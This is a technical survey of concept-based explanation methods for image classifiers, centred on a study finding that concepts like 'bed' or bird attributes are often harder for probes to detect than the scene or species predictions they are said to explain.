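# Concept-based explanations whose concepts are harder to detect than the predictions they explain

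## What a concept-based explanation claims and how detectability is measured

A neural network that classifies photographs turns pixel values into many layers of numbers, called activations, before it produces an output such as "bedroom". Neither the pixels nor the activations mean much to a person. Concept-based explanation methods explain the output using properties people have names for, such as "bed", "sofa" or "curved beak". These properties are called concepts, and the output being explained is called the target class. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, contrast these methods with ones that assign an importance weight to every pixel. Pixel weights can show which parts of one image mattered, but people tend to reason by grouping similar examples under a concept.

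*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy, Fong and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example. It explains a scene classifier's output "bedroom" with a weighted list of 37 concepts, beginning with +4.2 for bed, −1.5 for coffee table, +1.3 for sky and −1.3 for sofa. A picture's score for bedroom is the sum of the weights of the listed concepts it contains. A photograph with a bed, a cushion (+0.4) and a television (−0.9) scores 3.7, and without the bed it would score −0.5.

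Most readers will take this to mean that the network detected a bed and therefore classified the room as a bedroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues call it an implicit assumption that the network learns beds first and then uses them to predict bedrooms. The weights do not establish this, and the +1.3 for sky hints at a looser connection between concepts and predictions.

### Three computations behind one correlation

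The explanation "bedroom, because of the bed" could describe a concept-first network, which detects the bed in the pixels and computes the class from that. It could also describe a class-first network, which recognizes the bedroom as a whole and derives its bed score from the class, much as a person told only that a photograph shows a bedroom would guess that it contains a bed. Or the network may compute both "bed" and "bedroom" from shared evidence, such as curtains and a low lamp, with neither depending on the other.

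All three produce the same correlation. Suppose a network labels 50 of 100 photographs as bedrooms, and a bed appears in 45 of those 50 and in 5 of the other 50. The odds of the output "bedroom" are then 9 to 1 when there is a bed and 1 to 9 when there is none. Logistic regression, the standard way of fitting weights to a yes-or-no outcome, gives "bed" a weight equal to the logarithm of the ratio of those odds, ln 81, or about 4.4. This weight depends only on how many photographs have each combination of label and bed, so any network that yields the same four counts receives the same weight, however it produced its outputs.

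In *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) draw the causal graph of their data from class to concepts to image, because they assume that the class determines which concepts are likely and that the concepts affect the pixels. They fit their model in the opposite direction, from image to concepts to class, because the statistical strength of a link does not depend on its direction. They also train two predictors for each concept, one using the image and one using only the class label. The label-only predictor is a useful baseline because it shows how well one could guess the concept without seeing the image.

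To separate the computations, someone has to intervene. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, imagine a training set in which the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8, and a classifier good enough not to rely on the cars. Edit the cars out, and its output for "bicycle" hardly moves. Many explanation methods would name "car" all the same. The measure they propose is the average output with the concept put in, minus the average output with the concept taken out, everything else held fixed:

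CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, C records whether the concept is present, and "do" marks a deliberate change rather than an observed difference. Such changes are hard to make in real photographs, so Goyal and colleagues approximate them with a generative model. They concede that the model can learn the correlations they want to remove, for example by drawing cars whenever it draws bicycles.

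If removing the bed from an image barely changes the network's output, that is strong evidence that the bed does not drive the output. A large change is harder to interpret, because a network that recognizes bedrooms as a whole, with no separate step that detects beds, will also react to losing the bed's pixels. Testing whether the output depends on such a step requires editing the network's own concept score and observing the output, which only some designs allow.

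### How the explanations are made

The bedroom list comes from one of the simplest methods available. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the trained classifier on a probe dataset, a set of pictures whose concepts people had already labelled, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the classifier's output from those labels. A penalty on large weights pushes many of them to zero, which keeps the list short. Because people supplied the labels, the procedure doesn't use the network's internals, so "bed" can get a large weight even if the network has no bed detector of any kind.

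Some variants do use the interior. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, start from the fact that the last layer of many classifiers scores a class by multiplying the activations by a list of weights, the class vector w. They train a linear classifier for every concept on the same activations, which gives each concept a vector q of its own, and then write

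w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

where r is a remainder that no concept covers. The method adds concepts one at a time, always choosing the one that shrinks the remainder most while the weights s stay positive. In their illustration for "living room", wall contributes 24.8%, sofa 9.3% and table 6.25%, while 40.2% stays in the remainder. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, likewise split a prediction into a part that labelled concepts explain and a part that rests on features without names. Zhou and colleagues want concepts that are easier to understand than the class. That is a condition on the human reader, and it leaves open whether the network finds the concepts any easier to detect.

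Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, asks how sensitive the output is to a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect pictures of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures, and feed both to the network. At a chosen layer they train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Such a classifier is a probe, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept's vector v. For each image x of the target class they then compute the directional derivative

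S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

where a stands for the layer's activations and h for the part of the network that turns them into the class score. S(x) is positive if a small step towards the concept raises that score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive, so it runs from 0 to 1 and ignores the size of the effect. Because random pictures also yield a vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

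This does test the network's sensitivity to a direction, but what the direction represents depends on the pictures used to find it. If nearly all the "bed" pictures show bedrooms, the probe may find the direction that separates bedrooms from everything else, and the "bedroom" output is then bound to respond to it.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) attach concept names to individual units, or neurons. Their probe dataset, Broden, merges five labelled image collections and marks most of its concepts pixel by pixel. For each unit, they compare the regions where its activation is in the top 0.5% with the regions that people marked for a concept. They score the match by intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and it takes the name of the best-scoring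 concept. This is a low threshold, since a unit active over 100 pixels reaches 0.04 against a bed of 160 pixels when they share only 10 pixels (10/250 = 0.04). The name can only be one of the concepts labelled in Broden, and Bau and colleagues note that the method works only as well as the underlying dataset.

A concept bottleneck model builds the explanation into the network. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train one part, g, to turn a knee x-ray into scores for concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and another part, f, to turn those scores into an arthritis grade. The output is f(g(x)), so the image can affect the grade only through the concept scores. A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can change that score, and f will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues contrast this with a multitask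 model, which predicts the concepts and the class in parallel from the same image, so editing a concept score doesn't change the output.

The bottleneck guarantees that the output depends on the concept scores, but the scores may not depend on the concepts themselves. A deep network produces the scores, and the design doesn't prevent it from recognizing the class first and then giving high scores to the concepts that usually accompany that class. Koh and colleagues estimate how well scores and concepts correspond by measuring concept accuracy on held-out images, with the caveat that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still have high concept accuracy if the held-out images contain the same correlations.

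Yeh and colleagues note that a TCAV score shows that a concept is related to the output, but not that the chosen concepts account for the output. They describe a completeness score, which measures how much of the model's accuracy can be recovered from the concept scores alone. This doesn't show whether the network inferred the class from the concepts or the concepts from the class either, because concept scores derived from the class would easily achieve high completeness.

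### Learnability, salience and saliency maps

All of these methods can name a concept that the network detects poorly. Researchers measure how poorly using learnability, which is how accurately a specified kind of classifier, trained on specified data, detects a concept or a class. For example, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a logistic regression for each concept on activations from an 18-layer image network.

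Learnability is therefore never a property of the concept alone. Xu and colleagues put this formally in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They fix a family V of models that an observer may use, and define the usable information that X carries about Y as the fall in the observer's uncertainty about Y once X becomes available:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

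H_V is the uncertainty that remains when the observer uses the best model in V, and ∅ means no input. The pixels of a photograph may completely determine whether it contains a bed, but a linear classifier can use almost none of that information. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that processing can make information more usable without adding any, which is why a classifier learns more easily from a trained network's internal representations than from raw data.

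A flexible enough probe can score well by learning the task itself, so Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), also train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real task. They call the difference selectivity. When selectivity is small, one cannot tell whether the probe has exploited spurious features (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A low probe score is also weak evidence that the network lacks the property. Following Belinkov's survey of the field, *Excess Separability* (2026) takes a linear probe's failure to show only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network.

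Measured detectability also depends on the data and the labels. A probe trained on ten pictures of a rare object will usually do worse than one trained on thousands of pictures of a common object, even if the two objects are equally easy to recognize. If annotators overlook one bed in five, a perfect bed detector will find those beds, but each will be counted as a false alarm. When every image in a class gets the same concept labels, as in some bird datasets, the labels don't record what is visible in a particular photograph.

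Salience is how prominent a concept is in the input, for example how large it appears and how often, and it differs from learnability. A light switch has low salience in a picture of a room whichever classifier is trained, but it may still be easy to learn if the switches in the dataset always sit beside a door. A saliency map shows how much the class score would change with each pixel of one image. Despite its name, it measures neither salience in this sense nor learnability, and it doesn't identify the concept responsible. A bright patch over the bed could reflect the bed, the texture of the blanket or the corner of the room behind it.

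### Precision, base rates and AUC

A bed detector gives each picture a score, and a threshold turns that score into a yes or no. Precision is the share of yes answers that are correct. Recall, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of pictures with a bed that get a yes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of pictures without a bed that get a yes. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall.

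Average precision and AUC are two common measures that do not require choosing a threshold. Average precision is the mean of the precisions at each true positive when the pictures are ranked by score. If the only two bed pictures in a set of five rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. AUC is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, and chance level is 0.5. In the same ranking, the bed picture ranks higher in four of the six possible pairs of a bed picture and a non-bed picture, so the AUC is 0.67.

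Average precision has an awkward property when the aim is to compare a concept with a class. It depends on how common each of them is. Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, met the problem in a dataset with 4,528 people and 244 cows. They write precision as

R·N / (R·N + F)

where R is recall, N the number of true objects and F the number of false detections. With a large N, precision comes out high for the same rate of detection. Their solution is to put one constant N in place of each category's own count. The correction can reverse a ranking. For one of their detectors, average precision was 0.410 for people and 0.214 for cows, and after normalization it was 0.214 for people and 0.311 for cows.

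For whole images it is easier to work with an assumed base rate p, the share of pictures that contain the thing in question. Among n pictures there are p·n positives and (1−p)·n negatives, so N = p·n and F = (1−p)·n·FPR. Substituting these into the formula of Hoiem and colleagues and cancelling n gives

normalized precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR)

Hoiem and colleagues leave F as the observed count, while this version also rescales the negatives. The difference is small, and negligible for rare categories. Averaging the normalized precision over the positives gives normalized average precision.

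A detector's precision depends heavily on the base rate. A bed detector with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.05 has a precision of 0.8/0.85, or about 94%, if half the pictures contain a bed. If only one picture in 365 contains a bed, then among 36,500 pictures the same detector finds 80 of the 100 with beds. It also flags 5% of the other 36,400, which makes 1,820 false alarms, so its precision is 80/1,900, or about 4%.

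Ramaswamy and colleagues use p = 1/365 for scenes because their scene classifier chooses among 365 classes. The measure then treats even a very common object as though it appeared in one of every 365 pictures, which is unrealistic but makes scores for concepts and classes comparable. A detector that scores pictures at random gets about 0.3%, so low scores need to be compared with that baseline. AUC does not depend on the base rate. If the detector in the example answers only yes or no, its AUC is 0.875 at either base rate, so a detector can have a high AUC and still score poorly on the other measure.

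When classes and concepts are scored on the same measure, the detection gap is the amount by which a detector finds the target class more reliably than a concept used to explain it. If a network could recognize a bedroom only by first detecting a bed, its mistakes about beds should cause mistakes about bedrooms, and a large gap would be puzzling. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore hold that a concept must be easier to learn than the class for the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model computes. They add that being easier to learn would not be enough to show causation. But a network might combine several unreliable cues into a reliable answer, and a probe might miss a concept that the network does use, so it is unclear what a gap implies about an explanation.

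## The scene recognition study that compared beds with bedrooms

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the concepts in explanations such as the bedroom list are easier to learn than the classes. In the first version of their study, posted in July 2022, they described many concepts as "less salient and harder to learn" than the classes, and recommended using only visually salient ones. The version published in 2023 at CVPR, a computer vision conference, drops salience and recommends easily learnable concepts. This wording fits the evidence better because the scores come from trained detectors and don't measure how large or prominent an object is in a picture.

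### Scores for concepts and for scenes

The network to be explained is a ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, trained on Places365, a large collection of photographs labelled with 365 scene categories. The concepts come from Broden, the usual source of labels for explaining Places365 classifiers. To measure how learnable the concepts are, Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the 19,733 pictures of ADE20k, one of the collections merged into Broden, through a second ResNet18 trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and kept the activations of its next-to-last layer. For each concept that appears in more than ten pictures, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts from these activations whether a picture contains the concept. They didn't need new detectors for the scenes, because the scene classifier already scores them.

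The median normalized average precision was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes, with the base rate set to 1/365 throughout. The study found an even wider gap between bird species and their attributes.

The two medians are easier to picture at a single threshold. A detector that finds half of the pictures with a bed and raises a false alarm on 1.7% of the others has a normalized precision of 7.6%, the median for concepts. To reach 37.5%, the median for scenes, with the same recall, it would have to lower its false alarm rate to 0.23%. The typical concept detector is therefore much better than guessing, which would score about 0.3%, but at equal recall it makes about seven times as many false alarms as the typical scene detector.

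Zhou and colleagues had earlier reported a mean average precision of 78.4% for Broden concepts, also with a ResNet18. Their classifiers detected concepts at each position in the picture, used activations from a Places365 network, and were trained with 20 negatives for each positive. The ratio alone could explain much of the gap between 78.4% and 7.6%. A detector with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.01 has a precision of 80% when there are 20 negatives for each positive, and 18% when there are 364. The 7.6% is therefore useful for comparison with the scene score, which was measured at the same base rate, but not as an absolute measure of concept detectors.

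### The concepts behind ten scenes

The medians cover every concept and every scene, but an explanation of a bathroom would leave out most Broden concepts. Each scene's explanation may use the few concepts that are easy to learn. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this with Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which splits a class vector w into concept vectors q with positive weights s and a remainder r.

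Zhou and colleagues built the method's vocabulary from 660 objects and parts of objects, labelled in about 30,000 pictures. They retrained each concept's classifier five times on the negatives it found hardest, and rescaled its weights into the vector q. Because the last layer is linear, the same split applies to the score of any single picture with activations a:

w·a = s₁(q₁·a) + … + sₙ(qₙ·a) + r·a

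Each term is one concept's contribution to the score. For one picture of a topiary garden, hedge contributed 21.0%, palm 7.6% and tail 6.6%, while 46.0% stayed in the remainder. For a 50-layer network, the remainder averaged 65.9% across scenes, so on average the concepts in the vocabulary left most of the score unexplained.

Ramaswamy and colleagues drew ten scenes at random from these explanations and looked up the scores of the five concepts with the largest weights for each scene. All numbers in the table are normalized average precision, in percent.

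| Scene | Score | Five concepts with the largest weights | Harder than the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 43.3 | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 | 5 |
| Kitchen | 33.9 | work surface 24.8, stove 18.2, cabinet 10.3, refrigerator 8.8, doorframe 2.8 | 5 |
| Art gallery | 27.4 | binder 42.6, drawing 10.8, painting 10.5, frame 2.5, sculpture 0.7 | 4 |
| Kasbah | 50.2 | ruins 64.3, desert 17.3, arch 16.2, dirt track 8.9, bottle rack 4.2 | 4 |
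| Physics lab | 17.1 | computer 25.4, machine 4.5, monitor 3.3, bicycle 1.7, sewing machine 1.5 | 4 |
| Indoor store | 20.4 | shanties 72.5, patty 18.5, bookcase 13.5, shelf 4.2, cup 1.3 | 4 |
| Lock chamber | 36.5 | water wheel 47.4, dam 43.7, boat 16.1, embankment 4.8, footbridge 4.1 | 3 |
| Pasture | 19.2 | cow 63.7, leaf 21.1, valley 19.0, field 6.8, slope 4.1 | 3 |
| Performance arena | 38.8 | tennis court 74.0, grandstand 44.4, ice rink 40.7, valley 19.0, stage 11.9 | 2 |
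| Water park | 38.3 | roller coaster 73.0, hot tub 59.1, playground 44.9, ride 38.0, swimming pool 36.7 | 2 |

Of the 50 concepts, 36 are harder to learn than the scene itself. Every scene has at least one such concept, and all five are harder for bathrooms and kitchens. Bedroom was not among the ten scenes, so the table has no score for a bed.

However, "at least one harder concept" is a weak standard. In the water park row, ride trails the scene by only 0.3 points and swimming pool by 1.6. These differences could easily be noise, since the detectors were trained on so few pictures. Explaining "water park" by roller coasters, hot tubs and playgrounds shows no real detection gap. In the bathroom row, by contrast, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door all trail the scene by more than 24 points, although toilet comes within 3.4.

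Many of the concepts that score higher than their scene are places or large structures, such as tennis court, ice rink, ruins, dam and playground. A detector can recognize these from the overall look of a picture, much as it recognizes a scene. The small, ordinary contents of rooms score lowest, with cup at 1.3, frame at 2.5 and doorframe at 2.8. Some of the concept names are also odd choices for their scenes, such as shanties and patty for an indoor store, or bicycle for a physics lab. The method picks whichever vector best reduces the remainder, and a vector trained on a handful of bicycle pictures may point towards something else those pictures share.

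### Why a harder concept would make the explanation wrong

Ramaswamy and colleagues hold that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are no harder to learn than the predictions they explain. If beds are harder to learn than bedrooms, they reason, the network cannot have learned beds first and used them to predict bedrooms. They connect this to the common view that early layers of an image network learn edges and textures, and later layers learn parts and whole objects.

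The study does not treat learnability as sufficient, since a network may detect a concept very well without using it to predict the class. It describes causal explanations as the ideal and suggests image generators that add or remove a concept as one way to produce them.

The argument is strongest when a network has to detect the concept accurately to get the class right. The table does not show whether several weak detectors could support a strong prediction. It is also unclear how learnable a concept has to be. The argument about order requires a concept that is easier to learn than the class, but the recommendation is for concepts that are "easily learnable". Toilet, at 39.9%, is not easier to learn than the bathroom class, but it scores five times the median concept and would count as easily learnable under almost any definition.

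Zhou and colleagues call the explanations from Interpretable Basis Decomposition faithful because the terms add up exactly to the network's score. This holds however badly a vector detects its concept. If the "bathtub" vector responds mostly to white tiles, its contribution to the bathroom score is still real, but the word "bathtub" misdescribes it. Low learnability in this method is therefore evidence only against the names in the explanation.

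### How fair the comparison was

The scenes had several advantages over the concepts. The Places database holds about 10 million images, and training adjusted every layer of the scene classifier to tell the scene categories apart. The concept detectors were single linear layers on top of activations from a network trained for a different task. If the detectors were trained on 60% of the pictures, the study's usual split, they had fewer than 12,000 training pictures, and a concept with eleven positives had about seven in the training set. Missing labels would have lowered the concept scores further.

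Scarcity can't explain the whole pattern. Cabinets and paintings are common in pictures of rooms, yet they score 10.3 and 10.5, while roller coasters, which are surely much rarer, score 73.0. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried activations from a network trained on Places365 and found no significant difference, but they report this in a footnote without giving figures.

In another experiment, they replaced the last layer of the Places365 classifier with one trained on ADE20k to reproduce the original predictions. The new version agreed with the original on 75.7% of pictures. A linear layer can therefore recover most scene predictions from a modest number of pictures if the earlier layers were trained on scenes. This suggests that the scenes' advantage comes mainly from that earlier training, and less from the amount of data available to the final layer.

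The advantage given to scenes matters if the question is whether beds are inherently harder to recognize than bedrooms. Answering that would require training one network on beds and another on bedrooms, with equally many pictures and equally careful labels, which the study did not do. An explanation, however, concerns a network that already exists, so the advantage is part of what it describes. If a linear detector finds beds poorly in the last layers of the scene classifier, the final linear step has no accurate bed signal to use. The footnote about Places365 activations bears most directly on this and should have been a full table. Even if the last layers lack an accurate bed signal, the network might detect beds in an earlier layer and pass on only their effect on the scene.

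### Different pictures, different explanations

The concepts in an explanation also depend on the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same Places365 classifier twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, a set of 10,103 pictures that also belongs to Broden. The simple weighted lists changed almost completely. For a hockey arena, the concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For a corn field, they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, but tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal. Both lists for "bedroom" started with bed but shared no other concept.

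Some of this comes from differences between the two datasets' pictures. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room around it, while ADE20k's show whole rooms.

Methods that look inside the network also gave different results with the two datasets. Network Dissection, which names single neurons, gave very different names to 60 of 123 neurons according to the main text, and to 69 according to the appendix. It labelled one neuron a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the concept vectors learned from the two datasets for 32 concepts. The vectors detected their concepts well, with a mean AUC above 0.85, but their average cosine similarity was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated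 directions. In that layer's 512 dimensions, the similarity of two random directions typically differs from 0 by about 0.04. The two "bag" vectors, at 0.006, and the two "rock" vectors, at −0.024, were therefore no more alike than random directions, while the two "ceiling" vectors reached 0.267.

This result weakens the case for naming a vector after a concept just because it detects that concept well. Two vectors can both separate pictures with bags from pictures without them while relying on different cues, and at most one of them can be the network's own representation of a bag. *CoProNN* (2024) found a similar dependence on the example pictures when explaining animal classifiers. Broden's examples of "striped" were patches of tiger and fish skin, but its examples of "dotted" and "chequered" showed clothing, materials or computer drawings, and these worked poorly for describing animals.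 *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the same concern about language models, where researchers also search for concepts with far less data than the model was trained on.

### Which concepts an explanation selects

If hard concepts make explanations doubtful, it is useful to know when a method will select them. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) divided a concept-based explanation into two linear steps. The first turns the network's activations into concept values, and the second uses those values to imitate the network's output. They tested six settings, combining three kinds of concept value (people's yes-or-no labels, probabilities between 0 and 1, or unrestricted scores) with two targets (all of the network's class scores, or only its top choice). The network was again a ResNet18 trained on Places365, and the pictures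 came from ADE20k. From 309 concepts that occurred in at least 20 training pictures, they removed those strongly correlated with others, and allowed each explanation 16 or 32 of the rest.

Two settings typically shared only one of their ten most important concepts for a scene. With human labels as concept values, when the explanation had to match all class scores, the top three concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building (with a negative weight) and pillow. When it only had to match the top choice, still with human labels, they were cap, buffet and saucepan.

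Explanations built on human labels fairly consistently selected concepts that were more frequent, covered more of the picture and were easier to learn than those selected when the values came from the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that this is because the two kinds of value carry different information. A yes-or-no label for a rare object is "no" in nearly every picture, so it carries little information, which favours common objects. A computed score varies from picture to picture even when the object is absent, and it may carry information about other things, including concepts that nobody labelled. A hard-to-learn concept can then be selected because its score can carry that extra information.

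This is an interpretation that they did not test separately. If it is correct, a method rewarded for imitating the network may select badly detected concepts because their scores stand in for the class, so the vocabulary would not be the only reason hard concepts appear in explanations. The figures on imitation are compatible with this. For a network that tells indoor from outdoor scenes, the average distance between the explanation's scores and the network's was 0.93 with unrestricted concept scores and 4.20 with human labels. However, the unrestricted scores come from the network's own activations, so some advantage was to be expected.

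Interpretable Basis Decomposition also uses computed values, and its rule that all weights must be positive has a large effect on the explanation. With that rule, the concepts for "bedroom" included headboard, pillow and eiderdown. Without it, a concept's absence can also count towards the prediction, and Ramaswamy and colleagues obtained grandstand, coffee maker and doorframe. The first list's much greater plausibility is weak evidence of how the network works, because the method's designers chose the constraint that produced it.

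### Later tests with Broden concepts

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between Broden concepts and Places365 scenes. Later studies have instead examined what Broden detectors respond to and whether the named concepts affect the model's output.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained linear probes to detect 148 Broden objects, each of which appears in at least 150 pictures and covers at least 1% of the picture. They trained each probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. The probes' average accuracy was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. They then ran the horse probe, for example, on pictures without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary horse-free pictures, without using any picture labelled as containing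 a horse. When tested on the real objects, such probes were right 74% of the time.

The second set of probes kept about three quarters of the first set's advantage over guessing. The two vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors of sink and toilet, which share a setting. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that probes depend heavily on spurious correlations. Some of the false alarms may have been similar objects, such as cows taken for horses, or horses that the annotators missed, so the 74% does not measure background alone. But if even part of it does, the 7.6% median may make the concept detectors look better than they are, since a probe can be counted as detecting a bed when it has only recognized a bedroom.

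In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested a concept's importance directly by blacking out the region of a picture that contains it and measuring how far the class probability fell. They used 103 Broden concepts and networks trained on 20 classes from COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes and objects. They averaged the fall over 100 pictures and compared the resulting ranking of concepts with TCAV's. The correlation between the two rankings (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) was 0.03 for a ResNet18 and at most 0.12 for two newer designs.

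Factors other than learnability could have affected those figures. A black patch is unusual and can disturb a network, and Tokas and colleagues used another model to outline the concepts. They were also promoting a rival method that works by hiding regions. Still, the agreement is so low that a high TCAV score for a Broden concept is weak evidence that removing the concept would change the output.

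### Recognizing a scene before its objects

Research on human vision gives reasons to doubt that people recognize objects before scenes. According to the review *To Grasp the World at a Glance*, people who see a photograph for 20 to 100 milliseconds can often report what kind of scene it is but frequently fail to identify particular objects. They seem to rely on the general layout and the distribution of light and dark. *Biologically Inspired Scene Context for Object Detection Using a Single Instance* describes earlier experiments in which people identified a scene as quickly and accurately as a single object.

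The scene also helps people recognize objects. In *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, participants named a briefly shown object more accurately against a fitting background than against an unfitting one. The effect remained when the experimenters reduced the visual resemblance between object and background, and when participants knew where the object would appear. So people normally recognize a bed partly from the bedroom around it.

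The order is not fixed, though. *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* reports that people's eyes move towards an animal 30 to 40 milliseconds before they can tell a natural scene from a man-made one. In the table above, the animal is also easier to detect, with cow scoring 63.7 and pasture 19.2. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since reaction times in people and detection scores in networks measure different things.

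Several experiments show how much objects can help artificial networks recognize scenes. *A Dynamic Data Driven Approach for Explainable Scene Understanding* (2022) reports that a classifier given the true list of objects in a scene identified the scene much better than one given visual features. Its accuracy fell when a network had to predict the objects, and the great majority of objects could not be recognized accurately from the scene images. In *Scenarios* (2018), a classifier given an object detector's output identified ADE20k scenes correctly 63.9% of the time, compared with 80.9% for a standard network given the whole image.

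These results explain much of what Ramaswamy and colleagues observed. Knowing which objects are present helps a great deal in identifying a scene, so a regression on human labels finds strong links between beds and bedrooms. A network lacks those labels and has trouble recovering them from the pixels, but it can still identify the scene from layout, colour and texture.

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) provides evidence against a purely scene-first account. It found units that respond to particular objects in a network trained only to name scenes. The study also removed as much content as possible from correctly classified pictures without changing the network's answer. The reduced bedroom pictures usually still included the region of the bed. This shows that the bed's pixels affect the network's answer, but not that the network detects beds in a separate step.

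*Indoor Scene Recognition in 3D* (2020) used networks that classify rooms from three-dimensional scans, in which an experimenter can remove every point belonging to one kind of object. The network recognized far fewer bedrooms when the beds were removed, but just as many bathrooms when the bathtubs were removed. Removing walls or floors hurt almost every category, which suggests that the network relied on the overall shape of the room. The Places365 classifier works from photographs, so it may behave differently. But bathtub is also among the concepts that Interpretable Basis Decomposition gave for "bathroom", with a score of 11.1 against 43.3 for the room. If photograph classifiers behave like the scan network, an explanation that names the bed may be right for bedrooms even though one that names the bathtub is wrong for bathrooms.

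## Bird species explained by bird attributes

Ramaswamy and colleagues found a much wider gap for birds than for scenes, with a median normalized average precision of 2.3% for attributes such as wing colour and 65.9% for species. Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck models, built from the same kind of attributes, predicted about 97% of them correctly. The two results are compatible, partly because of how Koh and colleagues made their attribute labels.

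### One list of attributes for each species

The photographs come from CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species. It is the standard test for concept bottleneck models on images. For each picture, one crowdworker marked which of 312 attributes the bird has and how certain they were. The workers were not birders, and their answers are noisy. For example, some called a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown.

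To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow pictures, every crow was labeled "black wings", even in pictures where its wings are hidden. Koh and colleagues then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote. They acknowledge that the vote gives wrong labels for hidden parts and for species in which males and females, or young and adult birds, look different.

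After the vote, a picture's labels depend only on its species, so the network can solve the task circularly by recognizing the species and filling in the attributes from it. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compare this to a lookup table. A network that always recognized the species would have 100% concept accuracy, even if none of its scores for "curved beak" depended on a beak.

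Lookup would work almost as well with imperfect species recognition, because species that are easy to confuse share most of their attributes. Koh and colleagues' standard classifier, trained without concepts, misidentified 17.5% of the test pictures. If the wrong species differs from the right one in 20 of the 112 attributes, lookup would get 0.175 × 20/112 of the attributes wrong, or about 3%. The bottleneck models' concept error was between 3.1% and 3.4%. The 20 is an assumption, so this doesn't show that the models work by lookup, but it means their high concept accuracy is no evidence against it.

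A complete and correct attribute list also nearly always identifies the species, because each list has 112 yes-or-no answers and eight well-chosen ones are enough to tell 200 species apart. This makes another result in favor of bottleneck models harder to interpret. When Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who replaces wrong concept scores with correct values, species accuracy improved substantially. But the correct values came from the species lists, so each correction also gave the model information about the species. Koh and colleagues corrected only attributes visible in the picture, and they still describe the results as optimistic.

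Another of their experiments suggests that the concept scores depend on more than the bird. They pasted cut-out birds onto new backgrounds, using one kind of place for each species, and then shuffled which species went with which place in the test pictures. The jointly trained bottleneck model misidentified 48% of the birds, compared with 63% for a standard network, so the concepts gave some protection. Its concept error was 6.9%, about twice as high as on ordinary pictures. Shuffling the backgrounds should not have affected scores that depended only on the bird's own parts, although the pasted pictures may have been harder in other ways too.

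### How concept scores carry other information

A "curved beak" score derived from the species is a case of leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the named concepts contain. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the condition for a single concept as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept label, Ĉ the model's representation of the concept and Y the class. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

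Leakage can occur without lookup, even when the concept detector is trained without class labels. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with points on a plane. Each point belongs to one of three concepts, which occupy different regions, and to one of two classes. The border between the classes cuts across the concept regions, so a point's concept doesn't always determine its class. A network given the true concepts predicted the class correctly for 74.5% of test points, compared with about 60% for always guessing the more common class.

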